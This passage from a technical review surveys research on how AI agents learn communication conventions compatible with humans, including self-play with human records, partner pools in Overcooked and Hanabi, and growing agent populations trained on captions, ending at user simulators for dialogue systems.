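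No outsiders took part, so the experiment supports the claim that communities' languages are easier to learn only indirectly, through their regularity. It does not support the claim that they are more transparent, because someone who has never seen the language cannot tell from "wowo-ik" what the shape or direction is, however regular the rest of the vocabulary. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Community size matters when people create a new language*, Raviv suggests that the languages of larger communities may be more similar to one another than those of smaller ones. In the experiment, they were similar in how regular they were, but no two languages had the same words or divided the directions in the same way. Some groups combined up or down with left or right, and others had a separate word for each direction, as on a clock face. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, separate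 groups of sketching agents could read one another's drawings.

### Conventions in a language people already share

The analogy concerns people who already speak a common language, so neither the drawings nor the invented words test it directly. *Conversation, co-ordination and convention* (Garrod and Doherty, 1994) tests it more directly. Players described positions in a maze to each other in ordinary speech, some always with the same partner and others with changing partners from one community. The community developed its own scheme for describing positions, and its members' descriptions were more abstract and systematic than those of people who kept the same partner.

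In an invented example, a fixed pair might say "the bit sticking out on the right", while a community might settle on "row three, box two". An outsider who speaks the language would understand every word of the second description but might not know whether to count rows from the top or the bottom. The players had therefore developed a convention within their common language. Garrod and Doherty's experiments tested how the players coordinated with each other, so they do not show that outsiders would find the community's scheme easier to learn or could follow it without learning it. The result differs from that of the drawing game, where the communities' signs kept more resemblance to the things they stood for. The features that help a sign spread among many partners seem to depend on the task.

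Raviv and colleagues mention a less encouraging comparison, in which pairs and groups of three described unfamiliar icons in English. Both ended up with equally complex descriptions. One extra partner may be too few to make a difference, but Agarwal and colleagues used a similar number.

### What people bring to the game

The people in these experiments began with far more in common than agents that start from meaningless symbols. To connect a bone with a museum, a player has to know that museums display dinosaur skeletons. A drawing of Tinky Winky could start as the sign for purple only because someone else in the group was likely to know the programme. The players lived in the same countries and shared a language, and the outsiders who read their signs were mostly students like them. These shared associations make some signs better than others for almost everyone, so a community can select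 the better ones. Agents without such associations can reward only what their current partners happen to understand.

Dialogue agents trained on human conversations have some of these associations, so the analogy fits them better than it fits agents that invent a code from nothing. But people also know when they have a new partner. Caldwell and Smith cite experiments in which speakers adjusted their words to their audience, and the players in the drawing game added detail when they changed partners. An agent trained by the standard recipe, which hides the partner's identity, cannot make this adjustment. An experiment that hid partner changes from human players would show how much of the communities' advantage depends on the adjustment.

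## Joining people who already have a convention

An agent that talks with people joins a group that settled its language long ago. Even if training with many partners makes a whole population of agents agree on a convention, it may not be the one people use. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) showed this problem in simulated traffic. Ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Both kinds of group earned high rewards, but an agent from a left-driving group did worse among nine right-driving agents. Training with more partners from its own group would not have helped, since they all drove on the left too.

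In game theory, a convention like this is an *equilibrium*, an arrangement in which nobody gains by changing alone. Languages have far more equilibria than traffic. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to move there. If each landmark gets a different symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, all of which work equally well. Two pairs that each settle on a code at random have a 1 in 6,840 chance of choosing the same one. As expected, speakers communicated poorly with listeners from separate training runs.

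### Selecting a code from a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, *observationally augmented self-play*, adds a little imitation to *self-play*, in which agents learn only by playing with one another. The agents never meet the group they will join, but they get a small set of records of its behaviour. Each record pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member of the group took in it. Written as a quantity to maximise, agent *i*'s objective is

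$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Here $J_i$ is the expected task reward with the training partners, $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of records for agent *i*'s role, and $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent would have taken the recorded action $a$ given $s$. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

A single record rules out most codes. If it shows the group's speaker using symbol 7 for the red landmark, only 19 × 18 = 342 of the 6,840 codes still fit. A record for another landmark leaves 18, and a record for the last landmark leaves one. If each record shows a landmark at random, it takes 5.5 records on average to see all three.

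A speaker could learn the code from such records by imitation alone. A listener also has to know how to reach a landmark from anywhere on the map, which it can't learn from a few records. It can learn this through self-play, and then it needs the records only to learn which symbol means which landmark. The results fit this account.

| Task | Self-play alone | Imitation alone | Self-play with records |
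|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | May learn either side of the road | Inadequate with 20 records | Learns the group's side from 20 records, two per agent |
| Speaker | Fails with the group's listener | Sufficient | Succeeds |
| Listener | Fails with the group's speaker | Fails badly below 1,024 records | Succeeds with relatively few records |
| Hunting | Never learns to hunt jointly | Inadequate | Often learns it from a moderate number of records |

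In the hunting task, two agents could gather plants alone for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play never found joint hunting, because early in training a partner rarely turns up to help. Giving agents records of successful hunters made them much more likely to learn it. This suggests that records may also help agents learn English, which they would almost certainly never invent if rewarded only for a task.

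None of the tasks, however, had a group convention that gave a lower reward than an alternative. The possible traffic rules were equally rewarding, as were the possible codes, and hunting gave a higher reward than gathering. English may give a slightly lower reward than a shorthand that both partners know. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that the weight on imitation can fade over time, so that the records don't create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Fading the weight would be risky for a dialogue agent, because the partners could then drift to the shorthand for its higher reward.

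Their example of such an unwanted equilibrium also shows a risk in mixed populations. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If training forces one agent to choose A, the other four can still settle on B, because each then earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching to A. By the same reasoning, adding one frozen English speaker to a population of learning partners might not keep the others speaking English.

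### Signals without their meanings

Records of both situation and action can be hard to collect. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) call these records *paired data* and tried to use fewer of them by adding *unpaired data*, which are signals without the situations that prompted them. For a dialogue agent, a photograph with a human caption would be paired data, and a caption alone would be unpaired.

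Their method adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the group's signals from the agent's. The agent learns to fool it. The quantity to minimise has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda_0L_{\text{paired}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{unpaired}}$$

Unpaired data show how often the group uses each signal, which rules out some codes. In the earlier example, two crows, a gull and a heron are all equally common, and there are three words to name them. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to give each bird a word. If the group says "crow" half the time and "gull" and "heron" a quarter of the time each, only 12 of these fit. More unpaired data would never reduce the 12 to one, because the frequencies don't link words to particular birds.

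The experiments showed the same limit. In one task, a speaker guided a partner to a target with signals made of 128 numbers. The researchers gave the agent 4,096 unpaired signals and zero to six paired ones. With no pairs or only one, the agent could not tell which signal went with which situation. With two, three or four pairs, it did significantly better with the group's agents than did agents trained by imitation alone or by Lerer and Peysakhovich's method. Tucker and colleagues found that, across all their tasks, their method could match the others with about half as much paired data.

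Two pairs are very few, but the target never moved and the partner had only five possible actions. In a harder task, a network had to encode pictures of handwritten digits so that a separately trained network could reconstruct them. It needed 32 pairs to do nearly as well as two networks trained together. The number of pairs needed depends on how many choices the convention covers. Twenty records can be enough to learn whether a group goes left or right, but learning a vocabulary of 10,000 unrelated words requires evidence about nearly every word. In both studies, the group with the existing convention consisted of trained networks, not people.

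### A frozen pool of cooks

Collecting human data takes time and money, so researchers have also looked for ways to train agents without it. Much of this work uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this test and found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse with a model of a human player.

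Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that a better choice of training partners could overcome much of this problem. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 separate self-play runs. The researchers kept three versions of the agent from each run, from the beginning, middle and end of training. They froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool.

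Agents from separate training runs settle on different habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, both cooks can walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but they block each other if they walk in opposite directions. Since the frozen partners can't adapt, the new agent has to observe which way its partner is going and follow. Earlier versions of these partners give it practice with less skilled partners.

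Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with different agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to the other agents. It beat both an agent trained with a model of human play and agents from a population of 32 that had learned together in random pairings, the standard method. The number of partners was the same, so it mattered that the Fictitious Co-Play agent's partners came from separate runs and could not learn its habits, though its pool also included earlier versions of those partners, which may also have helped.

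Those earlier versions mattered more than the number of runs. The table shows average deliveries with a model of a human player.

| Training pool | Deliveries |
|---|---|
| 4 runs, three versions each | 8.4 |
| 16 runs, three versions each | 10.2 |
| 32 runs, three versions each | 10.6 |
| 128 runs, three versions each | 10.8 |
| 32 runs, final versions only | 4.7 |

A pool from four runs that included earlier versions did much better than a pool from 32 runs without them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice with partners who are clumsy or stand still, as people often did in these games, rather than from covering more conventions.

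Partners in a pool like this also develop only the habits that the reward allows. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup. All the self-play partners make onion soup, so the agent never learns to help someone who prefers tomato soup, and it spoils that person's soup. A pool of speakers trained only on task reward would similarly lack partners who use English if English were less efficient than the codes they invented.

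### How much of cooking is convention

Later work suggests that the original cooking game is a weak test of conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked in *OvercookedV2* why separately trained agents fail when paired. Two agents may follow compatible plans but differ slightly in timing or movement, and so reach situations that neither has practised. To test this explanation, the researchers collected situations that arose when different agents played together and started self-play games from them. The agents still trained only with themselves, so they had no opportunity to agree on a convention with others.

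The table gives agents' average scores with their own training partners before the slash and with strangers after it. In the two other kitchens, agents scored almost as well with strangers as with their training partners, even without this practice.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied situations |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
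| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with strangers come mostly from unfamiliar situations. The evidence for this is strong in Forced Coordination, but substantial gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in the other two layouts. Clashing habits may therefore still play a part, especially in the ring.

They illustrate the difference with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a bulb for Bob. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so the rules of the game fix its meaning. Bob only has to learn to read all the bulbs. Agents trained in self-play failed with strangers because they had seen only the bulbs their own partners favoured. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with everyone. Practice with random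 words would not help a listener in the same way, since no rule of the task connects the word "crow" with crows.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partners. They trained agents in ordinary self-play, with a single partner, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchen layouts. A habit like going to the third cell from the left is useless when the layout keeps changing, so the agent has to learn more general rules, such as keeping out of its partner's way.

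The researchers tested the agents trained in varied kitchens with 80 people, in two difficult kitchens that had not appeared in training. Teams with these agents scored significantly higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those two kitchens. They scored lower than teams with agents trained there using E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and learns to predict them. But people rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as better partners and collided with them less often.

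Changing the task works here because it breaks habits tied to one layout. Changing the photographs in a referential game would similarly discourage a code tied to particular photographs. But a pair could still use "heron" for every crow, and new photographs would not make that code fail because it applies to all of them. Varied tasks may therefore make a private convention more regular without making it more like English.

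### Relabelling what is interchangeable

A more direct way to remove arbitrary choices is to make them useless in training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) begins with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers gives 1 point, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point in training. But strangers who each choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The better choice is the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one with that reward.

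*Other-Play* finds this lever by randomly relabelling equivalent options for each agent in every training episode. If Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, the agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\!\left(\pi^{1},\phi(\pi^{2})\right)$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second strategy with its labels shuffled. A plan to pull "lever 3" now succeeds only when the partner's lever 3 happens to be the same lever. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so shuffling never moves it.

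Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or number and score up to 25 points by building five stacks in order. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers shuffled them. In some runs, they also trained the agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

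| Training | Score with own partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, shuffled colours | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Shuffling greatly improved play with strangers, with almost no downside. The extra task helped slightly more, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal content of hints. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and worse on three.

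The researchers had also trained two separate populations of four agents each, pairing agents at random within each population. Agents scored about 23.5 with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. Each population had its own arbitrary rules for colour hints, and Hu and colleagues found the agents hard for people to play with. Agents from different populations still scored fairly well together, largely because they seldom used colour hints.

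Shuffling does not remove every private convention either. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", so shuffling the colours did not change its convention. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to equivalences other than simple relabellings, again in Hanabi, but an algorithm that searches for interchangeable strategies is still not designed to find the one people use.

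English words pose a more basic difficulty. In the earlier game with a crow, a gull, a heron and a duck, the four words are interchangeable as far as the reward is concerned. If training shuffles them for each agent, a speaker's "crow" is equally likely to reach the listener as any of the four words, and the listener can only guess. If agents could point for a slightly smaller reward, they would learn to do so, since pointing works without labels, like the lever with a reward of 0.9. Over a longer conversation they might also work out a temporary code. But they would not learn that "crow" means a crow, because shuffling removes that information.

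A developer could declare that the words are not interchangeable and leave them unshuffled. Other-Play would then treat them as ordinary self-play does, and any of the 24 codes could arise again. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the meanings people attach to labels through shared experience. Words get almost all of their meaning this way, and people use such meanings to solve many coordination problems, for example by choosing a famous landmark when they have to meet in a city without having agreed on a place.

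### Where human records are still needed

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that its human players had several conventions for cooking together. But even an agent trained by pure self-play acted suitably in half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. A kitchen's layout allows only a few sensible plans, which agents can find without training with people. A partner's movements also soon show which plan it is following. In the game with 20 symbols, by contrast, a randomly chosen code has only a 5% chance of matching the group's symbol for any particular landmark, and a pool of 32 different codes has about a 0.5% chance of including the group's code. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

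Strangers can agree more easily on a signal they can find in the scene than on a word. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) encourage agents to direct their visual attention to the same prominent objects, and report better coordination with unfamiliar partners than symmetry-breaking methods achieve. Shared attention might help a listener guess which object a speaker means, but it doesn't determine what people call that object.

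In Hanabi, where experienced players have elaborate conventions for hints, recent work has returned to human records. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players from more than 147,000 games played by one online community. They first trained a network to imitate the players, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for moving away from the imitation:

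$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\text{human}}\,\|\,\pi\right)$$

Like Lerer and Peysakhovich's objective, this combines reward with imitation, but the penalty applies in every situation that arises in self-play, not only the recorded ones. In a separate test of training with scarce human data, Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games and tried several ways of training a partner for the stand-ins, including Fictitious Co-Play and methods that use no human data. They conclude that current methods still have significant difficulty producing agents that people can play with when each player has hidden information.

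A dialogue agent's partner usually has hidden information too, which is why they need to talk. Human sentences paired with what they describe are the equivalent of the recorded games. Gupta and colleagues, for example, combine captions with a population of partners.

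## A growing population that speaks English, tested with people

Gupta and colleagues trained speaker and listener agents on a limited set of human captions and on task reward, and kept adding new partners to the population during training. The agents were small recurrent networks with a vocabulary of 100 words, far less capable than today's language models. The experiment is still useful because people then played with the trained agents as speakers and listeners, whereas the judges in Agarwal and colleagues' study only read transcripts.

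### Captions before reward

The method builds on earlier work about whether an agent should learn first from people or from reward. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared the two orders in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* and found that learning from people first worked better. For some years, many researchers had planned to let agents invent languages in increasingly complex simulated worlds and to train them on human language only at the end. Lowe (2020) calls this plan an "unwritten consensus" in the doctoral thesis *Learning and evaluating neural network models for human-machine communication*, and admits to having shared it.

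The experiments used two referential games. In the first, the speaker described an object with six properties in a perfectly regular artificial language. In the second, the speaker described a photograph in English, and the listener picked it out of ten. In both games, agents did best when they learned from all the available examples before any training on reward. These were examples of the artificial language in the first game and human examples in the second.

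For example, suppose a game has ten colours and ten words, and the human examples cover only four of the words. An agent that learns the examples first and then plays for reward has to use the six remaining words for the six remaining colours, because it earns more reward with a separate word for each. It may still pair them differently from how people do. An agent that invents a code first might use "red" for blue and "green" for red. When it then learns from an example that "red" means red, it has two words for red and none for blue. In a similar test by Lowe and colleagues, agents that learned in this order ended up with several words for the same thing and could no longer do the task.

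Lowe and colleagues also tried an optimistic version of the old plan, giving agents a range of invented languages with exactly the same structure as the target language before training them on examples of the target. These agents still needed about three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as agents that started with the examples.

In the photograph game, however, one long stage of captions followed by one long stage of reward did much worse than alternating between the two. Each stretch of reward training usually lowered the listener's accuracy on English captions, and the next stretch of captions raised it again, with accuracy improving overall. Lowe and colleagues explain this by treating the two kinds of training as constraints. The agent's language has to agree with the captions and also work in the game, and fewer languages satisfy both constraints than either alone. Freezing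 the speaker during reward training helped slightly, though most alternating schedules gave similar results.

### Fifty pairs and one student

Many languages can still satisfy both constraints. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 speaker-listener pairs with 10,000 captions, starting each pair from a different random point. The agents often disagreed about the same photograph and did slightly better with their own partners than with others. The researchers then used *distillation*, training one new listener, the student, to reproduce the predictions of the whole population. The student understood English captions significantly better than a listener from a single pair. A majority vote among the original listeners did better still, but it requires running 50 networks instead of one.

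This uses a population differently from partner switching, because the pairs trained separately and never had to understand one another. The improvement probably comes from cancelling out individual mistakes. If three listeners are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right 78% of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the listeners share.

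The number of captions also mattered. Lowe and colleagues compared a student from a population that had started with 1,000 captions with one from a population that had started with 10,000. Both could play with members of their own population that they had not learned from, but the student from the 10,000-caption population did significantly better with English captions. Understanding unfamiliar members of a population therefore does not guarantee that an agent will understand people, even when every member has learned some English.

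### How the population grows

*Learning to Learn to Communicate* describes training one agent to adapt quickly to several existing populations, each with its own code, in the hope that it will then adapt quickly to people. *Seeded self-play for language learning* (Gupta, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) proposes creating these populations by having agents imitate a small amount of human language and then play among themselves. In both versions, the populations are complete before the adapting agent meets them.

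Because they expected the differences within such fixed populations to fade, Gupta and colleagues designed a procedure that keeps adding members:

1. A speaker and a listener learn from human captions. The program stores a copy of each.
2. A second listener, the *meta-listener*, plays with all the stored speakers for 60 updates. A *meta-speaker* does the same with all the stored listeners. Only these two meta-agents learn, and the stored agents stay frozen.
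3. The most recently stored speaker resumes training, on task reward, with the meta-listener as its partner for 80 updates. The most recent listener trains with the meta-speaker in the same way. This time the meta-agents are frozen.
4. The speaker and listener from step 3 train on human captions again for 25 updates, and the program adds them to the store.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the meta-agents stop improving. The store holds up to 200 speakers and 200 listeners. Once it is full, the program keeps a random sample of all the agents so far.
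6. The meta-agents train on the human captions one last time. These are the agents that people play with.

Only one side of a conversation learns at a time, which slows co-adaptation but doesn't rule it out. If a speaker picks up an odd phrase, the meta-listener can learn it in the next cycle and then reward the next speaker for using it. The regular return to human captions works against this. The stored agents are less independent than the 32 separately trained cooks of Strouse and colleagues, because all the speakers descend from one original speaker.

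### Training an agent to adapt

*Meta-learning* trains an agent to learn quickly from a little practice. Gupta and colleagues used a common version called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). For each stored speaker *S*, the algorithm works out how the meta-listener's parameters, $\varphi$, would change after one learning step with that speaker. It then measures the loss of the changed listener on other objects. The quantity to minimise is the sum of these later losses:

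$$\sum_{S\in\mathcal{B}}L_S^{\text{later}}\!\left(\varphi-\alpha\,\nabla L_S^{\text{practice}}(\varphi)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of stored speakers, $\nabla L_S^{\text{practice}}$ is the gradient the algorithm uses to adjust the parameters and reduce the practice loss, and α is the step size.

Suppose a listener has only one adjustable number, $\varphi$. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varphi^2$ with speaker A and $4.5(\varphi-10)^2$ with speaker B, so the best setting is 0 for A and 10 for B. The table shows the total loss for two starting points when α is 0.1.

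| Starting point | Total loss before practice | Total loss after one step with each speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 365 | 4.1 |

Ordinary training on both speakers would start the listener at 9, which gives the lowest total loss without practice. Meta-learning starts it at 1, close to A's setting and far from B's. The listener can start far from B's setting because its mistakes with B produce large losses, which make it correct itself quickly.

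In the experiments, α was only 0.0001. With a step that small, the best starting point in this example would be almost exactly 9, as in ordinary training. Real networks are more complicated, but the meta-agents may have differed little from agents trained in the ordinary way on all the stored partners. Two simpler meta-learning algorithms also gave competitive results, so the variety of partners may have mattered more than the preparation for fast learning. The finished agents didn't adapt to individual people during the tests anyway, and their only adaptation to people was the final round of captions.

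### Captions in English and translations into German

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two games. In the image game, the speaker described a photograph in up to 15 English words, and the listener tried to pick it out of ten photographs. In the text game, the speaker saw an English sentence and sent a German message of up to 20 words, and the listener tried to pick the original out of 15 English sentences. The researchers made the text game harder by choosing wrong answers similar in meaning to the right one. The main experiments used 5,000 human examples for each game.

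The next table gives the speakers' scores on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short sequences of words a text shares with a human version. The first row is an agent that learned only from human examples. The two single-pair methods also used reward. One alternated it with human examples, and the other had a student imitate a teacher trained on reward. The fixed population used the method from *Learning to Learn to Communicate*. In the population with replacement, speakers and listeners played in random pairs, and the program reset some of them from time to time.

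| Training | English captions | German translations |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Single pair, alternating | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Single pair, student and teacher | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Fixed population | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with replacement | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population | 29.3 | 25.2 |

The growing population scored highest in both games, and its listeners picked the right target most often. Its speakers wrote better English and German than agents trained only on the same human examples. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, partner switching at best preserved what the agents had learned from people, but here training with partners improved on it. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a way to get more from limited human data. A listener needs a specific caption to find the right photograph, and specific captions are probably also more like human ones.

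The fixed population scored slightly lower than the alternating single pair in both games, so having several partners did not help by itself. In English, the population with replacement improved on training with human examples alone by about four fifths as much as the growing population did, and in German by 70% as much. Gupta and colleagues replaced an agent in this population by resetting it to the version that had just learned from human examples. Each replacement was therefore a fresh speaker of English or German, whereas the newcomers in Li and Bowling's experiment knew no language.

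This suggests another explanation for the weakness of the fixed population. Both successful populations kept meeting partners that had recently learned from human examples. If the fixed population followed the 2019 recipe, its members imitated people first and then played among themselves, so their language may have drifted before the meta-agents met them. Gupta and colleagues did not include a fixed population whose members returned to the human examples just as often. That comparison would show whether variety or regular contact with human language made the difference.

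BLEU can also give high scores to text that people would find strange. For a photograph of people on roller skates, a speaker from the population with replacement produced "A group of people with roller skates road car road car...". The speaker from the growing population wrote "A group of people with roller-skates on the road and a white car". These samples are hand-picked, but they show that the system with the second-best BLEU score in the table could break down into repetition. In the text game, a different method of choosing words raised the score of the agent trained only on human examples from 20.8 to 24.6, close to the growing population's 25.2. The growing population's lead in German is therefore small compared with the effect of an ordinary technical choice.

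### People as listeners and speakers

Forty-five students played the games with the agents. In the image game, people tried to identify the photograph from each speaker agent's captions in 1,000 games, and each listener agent did the same with human captions in 400 games. The text game used 100 messages in each direction. The students did not know who their partner was and never played two games in a row with the same agent. This kept them from learning an agent's habits, such as always using the word "onion" for a cat.

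Agents from the growing population did better with people than agents from any other method, as speakers and listeners in both games. They came closest to the accuracy of two people playing together, which the researchers used as an upper limit. These results are direct evidence that the agents' language is compatible with people's, and the comparison with other methods shows that the choice of training partners can affect how well people understand an agent.

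The test was easier for the listener agents than ordinary conversation would be. Gupta and colleagues tried each student's caption on five other students and kept it only if at least four of the five games had the same result. They then filtered the remaining captions by how closely each resembled the one already in the dataset. The agents received mostly captions that people interpreted consistently and that resembled their own training data. The filtering doesn't seem to favour any one method, but it probably made all the listeners look better at understanding people than they were.

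Gupta and colleagues also tested how well agents trained on one collection of photographs and captions did on another, this time with agents as both speaker and listener.

| Training | Tested on a new collection | Trained and tested on that collection |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Growing population | 70.2% | 78.9% |

Agents from the growing population did better on a collection they had never seen than agents that had learned only from that collection's captions. They still scored almost nine percentage points lower on it than on the collection they were trained on, even though both contain everyday photographs with one-sentence captions.

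### Separating the partners from the captions

Gupta and colleagues also trained a pair of agents on reward alone, with no human captions. The pair's captions scored about zero on BLEU. But when the other methods had only 2,000 human captions to learn from, this pair had the highest accuracy in the image game, because its private convention worked better than the other agents' limited English. With 5,000 captions, the growing population was more accurate than the pair.

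The BLEU scores for English rise from about 0 with reward alone to 24.2 with human captions alone, 26.1 with captions and one partner, and 29.3 with captions and a growing population. On this measure, most of the agents' English came from the captions, and the growing population added a modest improvement. Adding the ingredients in a different order could change how much each one appears to contribute. It would help to know how a growing population scores without captions.

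The researchers then changed parts of the full method and measured accuracy in the image game:

- When new agents trained with a randomly chosen stored partner instead of a meta-agent, accuracy fell.
- When the researchers erased what the meta-agents had learned before each new round with the population, accuracy fell further.
- When they replaced the separate stages of caption training with a penalty for moving away from the agent that had learned from captions, accuracy stayed close to that of the full method.

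The first two results suggest that how the population grows matters and that the meta-agents benefit from what they learned with earlier partners. But an agent that starts over each time also has less total training, which may explain part of the second drop. The third result shows that the method doesn't depend on one way of combining captions with reward. It is weak evidence of how much human data the method needs, because the penalty also relies on human captions, through a network trained on them.

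All three comparisons measured how well agents understood one another. Nobody tested the altered versions with people, so it is unclear which parts of the method produced the advantage in the human games.

### Whether differences between partners fade

Gupta and colleagues attribute their results to the growing population staying varied while fixed ones became uniform. As evidence, they tested a fully trained meta-listener with all the speakers stored up to various points in training. As the number of stored speakers grew, the listener's accuracy varied more from speaker to speaker and the gap between the best and worst speakers widened, which they take as a sign of increasing diversity.

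The speakers, though, may have differed more in skill than in language. The store held both beginners and speakers with much more training, so we would expect a widening gap even if they all used words the same way. Practice with less skilled partners can help, as it did for the cooks, but this benefit is different from that of exposure to different conventions. Gupta and colleagues also did not measure whether differences within a fixed population shrank during training, as their hypothesis predicts.

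Cross-play gives better evidence that the growing population's language was less private. The researchers ran the procedure five times and paired every meta-speaker with every meta-listener. Accuracy was highest when both agents came from the same run, but it was barely lower when they came from different runs. Agents from the fixed-population method did much better with their own partners than with some partners from other runs. Every run used human captions, which probably explains part of their agreement. But the fixed-population agents had also learned from captions, so the captions can't explain why the growing population did better.

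Later work only partly supports the hypothesis. In experiments by Toquebiau and colleagues, agents that both spoke and listened settled on largely the same symbols, but agents that only spoke did not, even though their listeners understood them. Agents in a fixed population can therefore adapt fully to one another without all using the same symbols. Both groups began with meaningless symbols, and a population that starts with English might behave differently.

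*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, a 2024 review, cites the experiments with mixed learning speeds as a case where larger groups did help. This fits the idea that a population has to contain useful differences, but it doesn't show whether adding members over time is the best way to create them. No one seems to have independently replicated Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

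### One message and a hundred words

Most things in a photograph have no name in a vocabulary of 100 words. Lowe and colleagues, who used the same limit, left out any caption in which more than 30% of the words were unknown. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their speaker made mistakes when a picture contained something it had no word for. It described a young man with a lacrosse stick and a sports bag as "A group of people standing with bags, tie, and bottle". A missing word can also lead to a private convention, because the speaker has to use some other word, and a partner that is still learning can learn what the speaker means by it. A larger vocabulary would remove some of these gaps but also give agents more words to misuse.

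The human examples were captions and translations for the same task the agents had to perform. Gupta and colleagues left open whether general text, which is much easier to collect, would work as well. They acknowledge that their method also has to keep many past agents in memory, a drawback that grows with the size of the networks.

Both games end after a single message. The listener can't ask what the speaker meant, and the speaker never finds out which part of a caption was confusing. Booking a table or negotiating a price takes many turns. A person can ask for clarification along the way, but an early misunderstanding can also spoil the rest of the conversation. Good results with single captions don't show how these agents would handle requests for clarification or early misunderstandings.

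## Several user simulators for one task agent

Agents that book tables or handle refunds have to manage a whole conversation, so developers often train them with a *user simulator*, a program that plays the customer. The simulator receives a goal, such as booking an Italian restaurant in the east of town for five people, and reveals it over several turns. The simulator is usually frozen, like the pool of cooks in *Overcooked*, so the main risk is that the agent learns habits that work with the simulator but not with people.

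Experiments with restaurant booking suggest that training with several simulators reduces this risk, within limits. More recent work with language models has improved a single simulator by training it on what real users wrote, which also helped agents handle unfamiliar users.

### Six simulated diners

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulators for the same restaurant task and trained a separate booking system with each. They used 1,310 human conversations from the public MultiWOZ collection. Language models have since replaced the small recurrent networks they used, but the experiment is still a clear test of how well a system trained with one simulated user performs with another.

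A simulator has to choose the user's next action and how to word it. To choose the action, three simulators followed an *agenda*, a set of hand-written rules for working through the goal, and the other three used a network trained on the human conversations. For the wording, some simulators filled in templates, some retrieved a sentence that a person had typed in a similar situation, and some generated a new sentence.

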